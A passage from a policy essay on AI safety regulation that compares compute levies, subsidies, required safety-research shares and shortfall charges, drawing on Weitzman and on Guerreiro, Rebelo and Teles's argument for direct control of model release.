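The lab in Gan's model has no aims of its own and does what the regulator tells it. The model contains no prices or taxes, and it represents the competitor only as a deadline. It can be used to compare ways of dividing compute, but not to find what levy or credit would lead a real lab to choose any of them.

### Setting a price or setting a share

If capability research stays at 50 percent, raising a lab's safety share from 5 to 14.77 percent would almost triple its ratio of safety to capability work. To achieve this, a tax incentive would have to make safety research cheaper relative to capability research. How much cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which has not been measured.

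| Elasticity | Fall in safety's relative cost needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 percent |
| 1 | 66 percent |
| 2 | 42 percent |

A 10 percent compute levy makes the example lab's safety research only 1.9 percent cheaper relative to capability research, so it would fall far short of all of these. A large enough subsidy could reach them, but the government would have to guess its size. With a 66 percent subsidy, safety research would reach only 8.6 percent of compute if the true elasticity was 0.5, but about 44 percent if it was 2, which would leave almost no compute for customers.

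A required share gives a predictable amount of safety research at an unpredictable cost. Economists have compared fixing quantities with fixing prices since Martin Weitzman's work in the 1970s. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises his finding that fixing the quantity works better when marginal costs are fairly flat, meaning each extra unit costs about as much as the last. Suppose every additional safety project became worthwhile to a lab at a credit of around 50 percent. A 48 percent credit might then produce no new research, while a 52 percent credit might produce a large amount.

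Safety research may not fit that description. A lab might staff its first extra project with researchers it already has, but have to outbid rivals for the few experts available to work on later ones. If costs rise steeply, setting the credit at the wrong level changes the amount of research only slightly, but a mistake in the required share could be very expensive. This is a reason to start with a low minimum and raise it gradually, as AI Futures Project proposes.

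A uniform share also doesn't account for differences in labs' ability to do safety research. If one lab has excellent safety researchers and another has none, a 15 percent minimum gives the first no reason to exceed it and makes the second devote much of its compute to work it may do badly. A credit would reward the first lab for doing more safety work.

Lawmakers could combine the two by charging a lab for each dollar it falls short of a safety spending target. If the target were 15 percent of research spending, the example lab would need to spend $4.05bn on safety and would fall $2.05bn short. At 50 cents per missing dollar, it would owe about $1bn. The charge would limit how much the rule could cost a lab if the target turned out to be too high. Unlike a plain revenue levy, it would shrink as the lab spent more on safety research.

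The incentive could also take effect only once the danger was clearer. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the risks of automating AI research. If a lab's work crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift resources to safety research or serving customers. This avoids taxing safe research, but someone would have to notice in time that a lab had crossed a threshold.

Guerreiro and colleagues have a more basic objection to taxes. In their model, a developer decides how widely to release an AI system that could harm people who don't use it. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which makes the developer weigh the damage as society would. They show that this tax works if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than society.

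Suppose releasing a model would earn a lab $2bn but might cause $100bn of damage, which the lab would have to pay for. The lab puts the chance of damage at 1 percent, so it expects to pay $1bn and releases the model. The public puts the chance at 5 percent, so it expects $5bn of damage, a net loss of $3bn after counting the lab's $2bn.

The government could charge the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax gets both testing and release right only if it also corrects for the developer's private beliefs, including what the developer expects to learn from a trial. The government can't observe those beliefs, and a developer that had to report them would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct control instead. The regulator would either allow release or require a trial with a limited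 number of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow wider release.

Their argument is about releasing models, so it doesn't prove that a required share of safety research is better than an offset. They also assume that the regulator's view of the risk is the right one. But an offset would also be weaker if a lab and the regulator disagreed about the risk. An optimistic lab sees less value in safety projects and would turn more of them down even with a credit, so the credit would have the least effect at the labs where the public most wants a change.

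A required share would bind the optimistic lab too, but it could not make the lab care about the results. A lab that thought safety research was pointless could meet its quota with repetitive experiments that used a lot of compute but took little effort, leaving its best researchers free for capability work.
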